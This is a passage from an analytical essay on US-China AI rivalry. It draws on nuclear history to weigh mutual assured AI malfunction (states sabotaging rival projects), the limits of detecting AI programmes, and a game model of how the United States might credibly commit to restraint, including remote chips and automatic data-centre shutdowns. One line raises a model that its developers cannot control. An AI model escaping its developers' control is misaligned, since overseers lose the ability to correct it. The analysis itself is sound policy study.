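Some strategists want to create such a threat. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by being ready to sabotage rival projects. thezvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains why a government might go further. If a rival is about to build superintelligence, other states don't know what they will face but may believe that waiting will leave them helpless, so they might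 consider anything up to war. MAIM also has a weakness as a deterrent that nuclear retaliation lacked, because nobody has agreed which training run would go too far.

The threat of nuclear retaliation still deters the worst uses of AI. If an American or Chinese leader used AI to attack the other country's cities or government, the victim could reply with nuclear weapons unless AI had enabled the attacker to find and destroy them all. The threat is less effective against a cyberattack whose origin is hard to prove than against a missile, because the attacker might hope to escape punishment. It also does nothing to prevent an accident with a model that its developers cannot control.

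Satellites can see large data centres at least as well as they saw the tower at Lop Nur, but a building full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to train a model to design weapons. American analysts in 1964 misjudged the Lanzhou plant even though it made only one product. Programmes can also advance through better methods, which satellites can't see. Graylin says that neither government had much idea of DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025. Success may also be harder to detect than it was with the bomb, because a nuclear test shakes the ground and scatters fallout, while a developer can finish a model and use it privately for months.

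Americans could not examine a Chinese warhead in 1970, but anyone with enough computers can now download and test many Chinese AI models. Outsiders therefore know a lot about what China's published models can do, but very little about the unpublished ones.

After its first nuclear test, China needed well over fifteen years to field a missile that could reach Washington. Throughout that time, Americans could watch China's conduct while keeping overwhelming superiority. The owner of a trained AI model can copy it onto thousands of machines in hours, and if the model is good at hacking, it is useful at once, without a missile to deliver it.

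Other military uses take longer. Graylin says that approving a model for the Pentagon's most sensitive work can take more than a year, and cites reports that American planners prepared recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. He estimates that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind the best American ones, while VandeHei puts the gap at about six months. If an army needs twelve months to put a new model to use and its rival catches up in six, the lead is gone before the army can use it. Hacking may involve almost no delay, so the same lead could give a country six months of advantage there.

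These calculations assume that the lead stays the same. Graylin notes that the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, and he expects any lead in AI to be short too. But AI, unlike a uranium plant, can help design its successor. If it speeds up AI research enough, the side that is slightly ahead could extend its lead, and the other side might have only months to decide how to respond. A government could not then wait to see how its rival behaved, as Lyndon Johnson did when China had only a few weapons.

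### Could the United States prove its restraint?

In the early 1960s, Americans wondered whether to destroy China's nuclear plants before China could use them. Patell and Guest consider the reverse possibility, that China or another rival might attack the United States to stop it from using AI to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might attack because it feared one. They propose that the United States commit itself in advance to *restraint*, which means never using AI to threaten another country's survival even if it could.

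Such a promise would be hard to believe. A government's good conduct today is weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could resist it, and a peaceful president may have an aggressive successor. Pledging money would be a poor guarantee too, because a sum that matters now might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to show which kinds of commitment could work. An aggressive American government would gain an amount *V*, set here at 100, by dominating China, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The United States first sends a signal, and China then decides whether to attack. If China doesn't attack, the United States gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

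- If the United States sinks 20 into a gesture of goodwill beforehand, an aggressive government ends up with 80 if it dominates China and −20 if it doesn't. Domination is still better by 100, so the gesture changes nothing. The aggressive government gladly pays, because the gesture may prevent an attack in the meantime.
- If the United States ties its hands with a penalty of 20 for breaking its promise, the aggressive government also breaks it, for a gain of 80.
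- If the penalty is 120, breaking the promise yields −20 and keeping it yields 0. Even the aggressive government keeps it.

In the last case, China still cannot tell which kind of government it faces, since both make the promise, but it doesn't need to know because both will keep it. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become so powerful.

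Dissuading China from a preventive attack is easier if China is unsure about the danger. Before attacking, it would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that Washington will then use it against China. Suppose China puts these chances at 50, 60 and 80 percent, each assuming that the one before has come true. The chance of disaster is their product, 24 percent. If a preventive war would do a fifth as much harm as the disaster and would reliably avert it, China would attack when the chance of disaster was above 20 percent. American measures that cut only the last figure, from 80 to 50 percent, would lower the total to 15 percent, and China would hold back. But if China put the first two chances at 95 percent each, the same measures would leave the total at about 45 percent, and China would still attack.

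Patell and Guest suggest several steps that the United States could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could adopt a policy against striking first with weapons developed with AI. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force, and close the loopholes that let them delay reporting covert action. None of these steps would stop a determined president, but together they would slow a sudden attack and make it more embarrassing. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by convincing rivals that such weapons were about to arrive.

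Stronger guarantees would need new technology or unusual sacrifices. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked, or systems that automatically shut down its military data centres if it strikes first. An enemy might learn to fool such devices, and Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to agree to any of this today. Keeping chips abroad is the least fanciful of these ideas, as Chinese companies that rent foreign chips are already learning how much power the arrangement gives to others.

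Checking a promise about AI would be harder than checking whether warheads are in storage. Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that the known American models could not or would not help with an attack, and that there were no secret models. Inspecting the known models might show China how to build better ones, which Washington is trying to prevent. Ruling out secret models might mean tracking most of the large concentrations of chips in the United States.

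A promise of restraint might not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may feel safe enough if it expects to catch up before the promise breaks down. American export controls work against that expectation because they are meant to stop China from catching up. The better they work, the longer China would have to rely on an American promise.
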